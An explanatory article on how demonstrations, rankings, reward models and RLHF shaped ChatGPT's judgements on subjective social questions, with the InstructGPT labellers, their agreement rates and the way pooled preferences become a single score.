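# How human feedback shaped ChatGPT's judgements on social and cultural matters

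## How ChatGPT was trained from examples and rankings

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. People use it for sums and computer code, and also for questions that have no agreed answer, such as who was wrong in a quarrel or whether a family custom is acceptable. Its answers to such questions depend partly on the text it first learned from and partly on later training, in which people wrote example answers and ranked the model's own.

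A subjective question is one on which informed people disagree because their values, tastes or customs differ. The example "Was I wrong to skip my sister's wedding?" will show where human judgement enters at each stage of training.

In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) described the training only briefly, saying it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT", an earlier model, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Most of the detail therefore comes from the InstructGPT paper.

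### The base model and the demonstrations

ChatGPT began as a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. A base model has learned only to predict text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and drawing one token after another produces a passage. Given the wedding question, a base model may continue with a stranger's scolding from an internet forum, a kind reply, or three more questions from the same unhappy sibling, and it may do something else on the next try. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

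Everything after the base model is post-training. Its first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, or demonstrations. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, to write them (the ChatGPT post uses the term "AI trainers"). The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the labellers themselves. Training raised the probability of the labellers' words, token by token. Ouyang and colleagues went through the set 16 times. After one pass, the model was already getting worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but they continued because people preferred the results of longer training.

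If a demonstrator answers the wedding question with "You weren't wrong, but ring her this week", the model becomes more likely to give that verdict. It also becomes more likely to respond with sympathy, keep the answer short and end with practical advice. Both the verdict and the style can carry over to other family quarrels that no demonstrator wrote about.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI changed the demonstrations to whole conversations, in which trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's parts. In a conversation about the wedding, the trainer would also have decided how guilty the person asking sounded, which facts they revealed and whether they argued back. Trainers could consult suggestions written by a model as they composed replies, so a demonstration might carry the trainer's own opinion, a model's opinion that the trainer left in, or a mix of both. OpenAI's post does not include figures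 for how often trainers kept the suggestions or how many conversations they wrote. The company mixed the new conversations with the InstructGPT examples, which it had converted into dialogue.

OpenAI acknowledged that learning by imitation has a weakness, because demonstrators write from their own knowledge while the ideal answer depends on what the model knows. The company was referring to factual errors, but a similar problem can arise with social judgements. A trainer whose family excuses absences only for serious illness will write with that background in mind, and the model receives the judgement without the background.

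### Rankings and the reward model

In the second stage, people compared answers. For InstructGPT, each labeller ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. For ChatGPT, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked some of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives to each and had trainers rank them.

Suppose there are four answers to the wedding question. The first reassures the user, the second tells them they were wrong and should apologise, the third asks why they stayed away, and the fourth sets out considerations without giving a verdict. Ranking all four gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine would give 36. The next step uses only the order, so a labeller who ranks the second answer last has the same effect whether they disagreed with it or only found it curt.

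Probably few of the rankings concerned social or cultural questions. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers mark whether an answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, and such answers were too rare for a statistically significant comparison between models. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing. InstructGPT must therefore have learned much of how it responds to a family quarrel by generalising from rankings of answers about other things.

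OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second language model whose output is a single number, the score of an answer to a given prompt. For each pair of answers, the training makes this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

Here r(preferred) is the score of the answer that the labeller ranked higher, and r(rejected) is the score of the other. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The logarithm is natural, and the minus sign makes the loss positive. The first answer's score minus the second's is the predicted log odds that a labeller will prefer the first. If the reassuring answer scores one point more than the reproachful one, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers it is σ(1), or about 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller did prefer it and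 1.31 if the labeller chose the reproachful answer, in which case training moves the two scores towards each other.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift the scale so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. A high score means that labellers would probably prefer an answer to its rivals, but it doesn't measure how correct the answer is. The scores predict these preferences only roughly. In one experiment, the reward models predicted which answer labellers preferred about 72% of the time for the labellers they had learned from, and about 70% for others.

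### Reinforcement learning

The third stage needs no new human labels. The chat model receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more probable. In InstructGPT's training, each episode ended after one answer, so the score could not take into account whether the user rang the sister or how the sister took it.

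The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its aim is to make the following as large as possible, averaged over prompts and over the model's own answers:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) )

In this expression, x is the prompt, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives that answer, and π_SFT(y | x) is the same probability for the model after supervised fine-tuning. The averaged logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which measures how far the new one has moved from the old. The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by β, a number the developers choose. The penalty is needed because the reward model only roughly approximates the labellers' preferences, and a chat model trained to maximise its score without restraint ends up giving answers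 that score well but that people do not like. Ouyang and colleagues also added a term that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text, because the training had worsened its results on some standard language tests.

The size of β has a large effect on how the model answers a question like the one about the wedding. In theory, the best model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_SFT(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). If the fine-tuned model was equally likely to reassure the user or to reproach them, and reassurance scores one point higher, then reassurance becomes about seven times as likely as reproach when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but a moderate preference among labellers can still lead the model to give nearly the same verdict every time. OpenAI repeated the ranking and reinforcement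 learning several times for ChatGPT.

A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), does without the separate reward model. It turns the relation in the last paragraph round, so that an answer's reward is β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) plus a quantity that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Here π_ref is the starting model, which takes the place of π_SFT. In a comparison of two answers the shared quantity cancels, and what remains goes straight into the loss for a pair:

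loss = −log σ( β log[ π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) ] − β log[ π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ] )

With direct preference optimization (DPO), the chat model can learn directly from a fixed file of ranked pairs, which is simpler and takes less computing. The only information about which answer is better is still somebody's choice between the two. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists DPO alongside proximal policy optimization (PPO) among the usual methods. OpenAI said it used PPO for the first ChatGPT.

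### Questions with no outside check

In 2022 OpenAI trained its models on people's rankings even for tasks whose answers could be checked, such as arithmetic and programming. The company said ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense partly because there was "currently no source of truth" during reinforcement learning. That remark was about factual errors, which testers can still check against a source of truth after training. Ouyang and colleagues did this by counting how often models added details that were missing from the text they were supposed to work from. They found rates of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3, its base model.

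Nobody can make such a count for the wedding question. A reader can check whether the answer got the user's story right and whether it contradicts itself. But two people who accept every fact of the story may still disagree about what a sister is owed, and no further fact will settle it. The raters' preference is then the only standard, and it decides both what the model learns and whether the training counts as a success. By that standard InstructGPT did very well. Labellers preferred the largest version to the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to the full-size GPT-3. For a subjective question, this shows that the answers suited the people who ranked them. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of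 people", mostly their labellers and researchers.

Training on people's preferences also teaches the model things that nobody intended. ChatGPT was wordy in 2022, and OpenAI traced this partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive. Any user can see that an answer is too long, but a slant in what the model tells people about family duty is much harder to spot because there is no neutral answer to compare it with.

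During training, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user. Truthfulness and harmlessness came first only in the final evaluations. The labellers had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what each user wanted. When a user describes a quarrel with a sister, an answer can be helpful to the user without being fair to the sister, who is not in the conversation.

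### How post-training has changed

The three stages of 2022 are now the simplest version of a much longer process. According to Lambert, developers added more stages in 2024, along with rewards for answers that a program can check, and made large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning the centre of the work in 2025. In 2026 they began to train many specialist models and merge them into one, a method that Lambert says was also used for the latest GPT models. The research firm SemiAnalysis, in figures that Lambert reproduces, estimates post-training at 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 and 55% in late 2026.

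Checkable rewards have given mathematics and programming the source of truth that was missing in 2022, but they don't help with the wedding question. Lambert reports that developers now rely heavily on language models to grade answers that no program can check. In this method, called AI feedback, a model ranks or scores answers in place of a person. Human judgement then enters a step earlier, through the material the grading model learned from and the instructions its developers gave it.

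OpenAI also trains towards written rules. Since 2024 it has published a Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company thinks very capable models still need rules. In mathematics, intelligence can often replace detailed rules. An earlier Spec told models to show their working on hard calculations, and newer models learn to do this through reinforcement learning. But OpenAI argues that in ethics, intelligence alone "does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". The company mentions deliberative alignment, a technique that trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers. In October 2026 it reorganised the Spec around five values because, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations that their instructions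 do not cover, which usually include the wedding question.

OpenAI has not published details of how much each ingredient contributes to the current ChatGPT. It states that the Spec leaves out exact training recipes and is not a full account of the training. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the GPT-5.2 training data in one general sentence, which mentions material that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" but gives no proportions. (A system card is the safety document that accompanies a model.) *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has at most two pages on data and training, and at most two in a later part headed "Alignment Values Training". The 2022 post established that people had ranked the answers, but OpenAI's accounts of the Spec and of the GPT-5.2 data do not reveal whether a labeller, a grading model or a written rule would now decide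 between two replies about the wedding.

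## What the training records say about whose judgements were used

The record is much better for the models of 2022, because the InstructGPT paper has appendices on hiring, instructions and the make-up of the data. The figures in them are for InstructGPT, and OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT doesn't establish that the same people worked on both.

Ouyang and colleagues answer the question "Who are we aligning to?" by describing three groups of people. Labellers wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. Researchers at OpenAI wrote the labellers' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, so they strongly influenced which questions were judged.

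The balance between labellers and customers changed from stage to stage:

| Training stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | Demonstrations |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rankings |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Labellers wrote most of the early prompts because GPT-3's users seldom typed instructions, and OpenAI needed some to start with. Half of the demonstrations labellers wrote for their own prompts were no longer than 18 tokens, perhaps a dozen words. That is enough to say whether someone was wrong to miss a wedding, but not to give many reasons.

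The customers tried OpenAI's models on a web page called the Playground, where OpenAI told them it might train on what they typed. For most of the project, they came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group towards the company's networks. Some customers were building products for other people, whose interests may differ from those of a business that wants to keep them on its platform. Labellers saw only the prompt and did not know who would read the answer.

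### How OpenAI chose the labellers

OpenAI hired its 40 or so contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a supplier of labelled data. It wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers. Because it could not legally hire by demographic group, it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about, and considered their answers.

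The researchers used their own judgements to assess candidates in the other three parts of the screening. First, candidates flagged sensitive text in a set of prompts and answers that the researchers had already flagged. Sensitive text meant anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, including political and judgemental text. Candidates also ranked several answers to customers' prompts, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Finally, candidates wrote replies to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers marked the replies from 1 to 7. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on the flags and on the rankings, and an average mark of 6 for the replies, though the final choice was subjective.

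A candidate could score badly at the flagging either by being careless or by having a different idea of what is offensive, and the score doesn't show which. Suppose one of the answers tells a woman that she owes her parents a grandchild. The researchers flag it as judgemental, but a candidate who often hears the same remark from family lets it pass and loses a mark. Enough lost marks would put the candidate below the cutoff, so the people who passed had, on the whole, a sense of what is sensitive close to that of a few researchers.

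The cutoff was not especially strict. Researchers on an earlier text-summarising project had agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and candidates had to agree with the researchers about as often, though on different material.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that labellers can have. In the first, they extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and should answer as the designers would. In the second, their answers are evidence about something outside the company, such as a fact or what a community finds offensive. In the third, they have authority to decide, because they represent the wider population and the developer has agreed to accept their decisions. Coyne regards testing people against the designers' own labels as a clear sign of the first role, and OpenAI's screening of labellers for InstructGPT fits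 that description.

Ouyang and colleagues print the instructions from the final evaluations, which told labellers to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. OpenAI picked labellers partly for agreeing with its researchers, then asked for their own preferences where the rules didn't settle a case. The labellers could hardly claim authority in Coyne's sense, which would require a random or representative sample of the public.

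Magee, Arora and Munn (2022), in *Structured Like a Language Model*, put more weight on the researchers, whose judgements they think pass into the model through how they select and instruct contractors in insecure work. They add that OpenAI's description of coaching its labellers could equally describe training the model. The size of the labelling team partly supports their reading. Ouyang and colleagues kept it small because this made it easier to communicate closely with people who were doing the job full-time.

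Some evidence suggests that the screening made little difference. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them the test, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened labellers did. But only 0.8% of the test prompts asked for a moral judgement. If the second group had reversed all its preferences on those prompts, the overall result would have moved by less than one percentage point, which is smaller than the three-point margin of error on the paper's main comparison. Differences over opinionated content in general would have been easier to detect, because 11.2% of the test prompts asked for such content.

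### The survey of 19 labellers

Ouyang and colleagues sent the labellers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with 5% from each of seven other countries. These percentages would fit 18 answers from four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of the other seven countries. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35. Nearly 90% had a degree, and more than a third had a master's.

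About half the team did not reply. There is also no way to tell how much of the ranking each respondent did, and a few labellers could have supplied most of it. The published results cover gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not religion, politics or family life, any of which would better predict how somebody would judge a person who skipped a sister's wedding. Nationality is a poor substitute because young graduates who do freelance work in English for an American company are not typical of Bangladesh, the Philippines or even the United States.

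The paper describes the labellers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, which is slightly imprecise because Bangladesh is in South Asia. Ten respondents gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian entry, so the Bangladeshis probably chose the closest option.

Later writers have drawn broader conclusions from the survey than it supports. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) describes OpenAI's annotators as predominantly Filipino and Bangladeshi, at "50% of all crowd workers". The survey's figure is 44%, which represents eight people on one project.

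The labelers' nationalities are also a poor guide to the model's opinions. When researchers gave opinion surveys to later chat models, the answers leaned American and liberal, which would be hard to predict from a group with more Filipinos and Bangladeshis than Americans. The instructions to the labelers, the way they were screened and the text used to train the base model could each have contributed to this lean.

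### How often the labellers agreed

The labellers screened for agreement with the researchers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the unscreened labellers did so 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore did not produce a group that agreed more among themselves. Choosing at random between two answers, with no ties, would give about 50% agreement.

An agreement rate of 73% could arise in very different ways. Every comparison might have had one answer that most labellers favoured, with each labeller independently departing from the majority about one time in six. The labellers would then share a preference, and collecting more labels would make it clearer despite the noise. The same rate would result if labellers were unanimous on 45% of the comparisons and evenly split on the other 55%. In that case, more than half of the comparisons would have no shared preference for the reward model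 to learn.

We can't tell from InstructGPT's training data which is closer to the truth, because OpenAI saved money by giving most comparisons to only one labeller. Ouyang and colleagues list this as a limitation, since repeated labels would have shown where the contractors disagreed. They also don't report a separate agreement rate for moral questions, on which labellers would probably disagree more than on summaries. Unclear instructions are probably not the main reason for disagreement, as all 19 survey respondents said they knew what the task required.

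For a question like the one about the wedding, then, the record would usually contain one person's ranking, which might not even reflect a settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot when asked, especially about values. They examined two sets of human feedback (not InstructGPT's) and found that raters were inconsistent in systematic ways that leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's view of whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of the prompts.

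### How little of the data concerned social judgement

Labellers also tagged the prompts by type. Of the prompts used to train the reward model, 1.1% asked for a moral judgement and 7.7% for opinionated content. Among the prompts used for demonstrations, the shares were 0.3% and 8.6%.

The 1.1% is about 365 prompts, or nine for each labeller, and the 0.3% is fewer than 40 demonstrations. These counts are rough, because the tags changed during the project and not every prompt received every tag. They probably also understate how much social judgement the work involved. A question about how to deal with an angry sister might have been tagged as advice, a tag that applied to 3.9% of the test prompts. A request to write her an apology would count as a piece of writing, but the labeller would still have to decide how apologetic it should be.

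Very little of the reward model's training data dealt directly with family duty. A labeller who liked a warm tone in a product description may have had some influence on how the model replies to an estranged brother, but nobody can trace that influence through the published data.

The data was also almost entirely in English. An automatic classifier identified about 96% of it as English, and Ouyang and colleagues thought the true share might be 99% or more. Their list of other languages in the data includes Esperanto and Tibetan but not Bengali or Filipino, the national languages of the two largest groups in the survey. The evaluation instructions asked labellers to think internationally, for instance by not assuming that "football" means the American game. That is sensible advice about vocabulary, but it doesn't help labellers judge what a family in Dhaka would think of an empty seat at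 a wedding.

### The labelling form and the habit of hedging

Labellers filled in a form for each answer, giving it a mark from 1 to 7 and ticking yes or no beside a list of descriptions. They then ranked all the answers to the prompt. In the paper's screenshot of the form, the last description is "Expresses moral judgment". It comes after failing to follow the instruction, being inappropriate for a customer assistant, sexual content, violent content, encouraging violence or self-harm, denigrating a protected class and giving harmful advice.

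The reward model was trained only on the order of the answers, not on the ticks. But a labeller who had just ticked "yes" for moral judgement at the end of that list might well have seen it as a fault and ranked the answer lower. This is a guess, because the printed instructions don't describe moral judgement as a fault, and Ouyang and colleagues did not test whether the form affected the rankings.

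InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, saying that there was no one answer and then listing several. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it said that no one could accurately predict the result and brought up the cannonball's size, weight and density. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered some theories and concluded that this was "ultimately up to each individual". Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. They suspected that labellers had therefore tended to favour answers that hedged, and that the reward model had learned this preference.

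They did not test this explanation with an experiment, but it is plausible, and it matters for subjective questions. When a chatbot tells someone that only they can decide whether they were wrong to miss the wedding, it sounds like respect for different ways of running a family. In a 2022 model, that reply may have come from the same habit as the answer about the socks.

### Two tests of stereotypes

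OpenAI had looked for labellers who were alert to the concerns of different groups, so one might expect InstructGPT to show less prejudice than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with modified versions of two collections of paired sentences, Winogender, which concerns gender, and CrowS-Pairs, which covers a wider range of social stereotypes. The two sentences in a pair might differ, for example, only in whether a nurse is "he" or "she". If p is the model's probability for one sentence relative to the other, the score is the entropy in bits:

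H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A model with no preference between the sentences has p = 0.5 and scores 1, the maximum. If it favours one of them nine times out of ten, it scores about 0.47. On this measure InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and when the researchers told it to be respectful, it scored as more biased.

One weakness of the measure is that it also counts a strong preference for the sentence that contradicts the stereotype as bias. Ouyang and colleagues thought the respectful version simply favoured one sentence more strongly, whether or not it was the stereotypical one. The tests also measure the probabilities of sentences, not verdicts on anyone's conduct. Still, they provide no evidence that the careful hiring had made the model fairer between groups.

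InstructGPT's output was less toxic than GPT-3's when it was instructed to be respectful, about as toxic without that instruction, and much more toxic when the researchers asked for toxic text. Labellers had put helpfulness first during training, and the model had learned to follow instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that researchers, labellers or customers were the right people to supply the preferences. They thought it impossible to train one system that suits everyone at once or makes compromises everyone would endorse.

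### OpenAI's guidelines for reviewers

Within a few months of ChatGPT's launch, users were sharing answers that they considered politically biased or offensive. In *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), OpenAI conceded that many of the complaints were valid and explained how it directed the people who rated answers, whom it now called "reviewers". They worked from written guidelines, and OpenAI met them every week to go over questions. The guidance ranged from specific instructions, such as not completing requests for illegal content, to broad ones, such as not taking a position on controversial topics. Reviewers were not to favour any political group, and OpenAI described any biases that emerged anyway as "bugs, not features".

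That phrase makes sense for party politics, where the guidelines set a standard that an answer can fail to meet. It is harder to apply to a family quarrel, because a bug is a departure from what the designers intended, and they may have had no intention about how much a brother owes a sister. OpenAI said it could not write detailed instructions for every input, so on many personal questions reviewers must have had little more than general principles to go on.

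OpenAI released part of the guidelines with the post. They were dated July 2022, some months before ChatGPT came out. Fortune (2023) reported that they had a section on "culture war" topics, such as abortion, homosexuality, transgender rights and "cultural conflicts based on values, morality, and lifestyle". The guidelines allowed ChatGPT to give a user an argument for burning more fossil fuels. It was not to argue for genocide or terrorist attacks in its own voice, but should describe the arguments of historical people and movements.

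Hardly anyone would object to treating fossil fuels and genocide differently, but the guidelines require somebody to decide which disagreements are respectable. For ChatGPT, OpenAI decided first and the reviewer second. The wedding could be treated either way, depending on why the user missed it. If the user stayed away because the sister was marrying outside the family's religion, the quarrel is a conflict of values under the guidelines, and a reviewer might have preferred an answer without a verdict. If the user overslept, the same reviewer could reasonably have preferred a plain "yes, you were wrong". Many real cases are less clear, and in those the reviewer's own idea of what counts as controversial would have determined which answer they preferred.

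### Who rates answers now

In the same post OpenAI said it was working to share aggregated demographic information about its reviewers, whose backgrounds it called "an additional source of potential bias". It does not appear to have published any. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on what they disclose, covers two of OpenAI's 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, in its *OpenAI Transparency Report*. The report gives OpenAI zero on each of three disclosures: where its new human-written data came from, what instructions were given to the people who produced it, and their pay, location and protections. These scores measure only disclosure, so the practices themselves may be good or bad. In 2025 OpenAI did publish *Collective alignment*, which surveyed more than 1,000 members of the public, rather than the people it pays to rate answers, on how its models should behave.

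Other developers are not much more open. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents on six families of models, including OpenAI's from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Companies mostly explained what form the human feedback took, but said little about how they selected and trained the raters or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the data. In recent work, they did not disclose how they collected the data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still lists "Who is completing the data?" among the field's open questions. It adds that outsiders cannot check whether a finished model behaves as the instructions to its annotators specified.

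Information about the current workforce has to come from journalists. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people training the models behind ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Gemini as professionals facing layoffs, writers short of work, employees working a second job in the evenings and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) also reports that start-ups are paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models.

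The most detailed account is a Chinese article, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). It describes the experience of Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist who moved into content marketing and lost that work to automation. She found a job through Mercor, a company that sells training data and says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. OpenAI has been one of its clients. On her first project, several hundred people invented questions that users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers checked the results. The project stopped after two days, and Katya never learned whose model she was training because the managers referred only to "the client".

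On her next project she rated conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English. Among other things, she had to judge whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. That is a social judgement, and the users might have judged the tone differently. Since the client was anonymous, her story is evidence about the industry but can't be tied to ChatGPT.

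If her first project is typical, the work has changed since 2022. InstructGPT's labellers mostly ranked answers, while Katya and her colleagues also wrote the standards a good answer should meet. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such criteria because a financial analysis or advertising copy has no objective test of quality. Written criteria can be applied to far more answers than one person could rank, and whoever writes them influences every rater who applies them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) points out that raters who give their "preference" are often following such a rubric rather than their own opinion.

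Hiring professionals makes sense where relevant expertise exists. In Coyne's terms, their answers are evidence, and an accountant's view of a balance sheet is better evidence than a passer-by's. It is much less clear what qualification would make someone a better judge of whether a person should have gone to a sister's wedding.

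## What happens to disagreement when rankings become one score

Even a carefully chosen group of labellers will disagree about the wedding. The reward model still gives each answer a single score, and the chat model then trains on that score alone. The mathematics of both steps determines how the disagreement affects the chat model, and the result doesn't always match the majority's preference.

### A 60/40 split between two answers

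Suppose 60% of labellers prefer an answer that reassures the user and 40% prefer one that reproaches them. Let d be the reward gap, the reassuring answer's score minus the reproachful one's. Over many labels, the average loss is

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

The slope of this curve is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is smallest where σ(d) = 0.6, which gives a gap of d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. No information about the disagreement has been lost yet, because anyone who knew the gap could calculate the 60/40 split from it.

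Reinforcement learning then changes the proportions. If the fine-tuned model was equally likely to give either answer, the model that maximizes the RLHF objective reassures the user with probability σ(0.405/β), where β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

| β | Odds of reassurance | Chance of reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | about 98% |
| 0.02 | about 640 million to 1 | almost 100% |

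The labellers are the same in every row. At β = 1 the model's answers split in the same proportions as the labellers' preferences, and at β = 0.02 a user would almost never see the answer that four labellers in ten preferred. With no penalty, the model with the highest average reward always gives the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51/49 split, where that model gives the majority's answer every time.

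These figures assume that the reward model reproduces the 60/40 split exactly, that the chat model can represent any set of probabilities, and that training reaches the true optimum. InstructGPT's training met none of these conditions fully. Only one labeller judged most comparisons, so a split could show up only through similar prompts that other people had judged.

Developers also stop training before the model reaches the optimum. Xiao and colleagues infer from public statements that OpenAI used early stopping, and they expect it to reduce the distortion without removing it, since training still moves the model toward the same distorted target. The stopping point probably matters a lot. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that without a KL penalty, the variety of a model's outputs kept falling as training went on, though it tested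 planning tasks, not opinions. OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT gives no value for β, so readers can't use the table to work out how one-sided ChatGPT became. Measuring how far real training amplifies a majority requires experiments.

### Three answers, and a compromise that wins

With only two answers, the majority's choice always gets the higher score. A third answer can change that. Suppose the candidates are:

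- A: "You did nothing wrong."
- B: "You had your reasons, but ring her and say you're sorry you missed it."
- C: "You were wrong and owe her an apology."

Say 60% of labellers rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each answer then wins the following share of its comparisons:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
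| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most labellers prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but if they compare every pair equally often, B gets the highest score. Minimising the loss for these figures puts B about 0.31 above A and C about 1.24 below A. The reward model would therefore predict that 58% of labellers prefer B to A, when only 40% do. This happens because one score per answer can't reproduce all three win rates, and the scores that fit best overall reverse the order of A and B. If the chat model starts out equally likely to give each answer, the optimal model at β = 0.1 would give B about 95% of the time.

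Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that, in general, fitting a single score to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count. Under this voting rule, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. A hundred of the labellers above would give A 120 points, B 140 and C 40, the same order as the average win rates.

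At the minimum of the loss, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, because otherwise a small change to the answer's score would improve the fit. Raising an answer's score raises all its predicted win rates. So if B wins more often on average than A, B must have the higher score, because with an equal or lower score its predicted average could not exceed A's.

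*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how an answer can get a high Borda score by being acceptable against many rivals, even if another answer has more support in a direct contest. That can be a sensible compromise, and B is probably good advice about the wedding. The usual complaint is that the rule also rewards blandness, because an answer that some people love and others hate loses to one that everybody finds tolerable. This effect may partly explain InstructGPT's hedging, along with the labellers' instructions, although nobody has tested the idea on its data.

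The outcome also depends on which answers are in the comparison. If the model had never written C, labellers would have compared only A and B, and A would have won by 60 to 40. If three rewordings of A are added, and labellers rank them next to A and choose among the four at random, A's average win rate is 54% against B's 52%, so A comes first again even though nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce such near-copies all the time. They describe a correction that gives less weight to an answer when many others are close to it, but a developer who uses it has to decide when two answers count as close, such as whether "You did nothing wrong" and "You did nothing wrong, but she may be hurt" are one opinion or two.

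Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training the reward model, treating the minority's labels as mistakes. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so this routine data-cleaning step would change the model's top-ranked answer from B to A.

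The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, which can cause a worse failure. Halpern and colleagues report that, in a simplified linear model, the reward model can score one answer higher even when every labeller prefers the other, because adjusting the parameters to correct this pair would worsen the fit to more common comparisons. Their theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are frequent.

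### Hidden context and strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a labeller's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, the criteria they were applying, or a passing mood. For the wedding question, hidden context could be the labeller's family history.

In one illustration, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Poorer students lose information they may need to afford college, while the majority gains only a little convenience. This can happen because comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong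 one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the answer with the highest average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels. A 50/50 split could come from a hundred people who hardly care or from two groups of fifty who care intensely. The researchers don't claim that strong feelings should always count for more, and they warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

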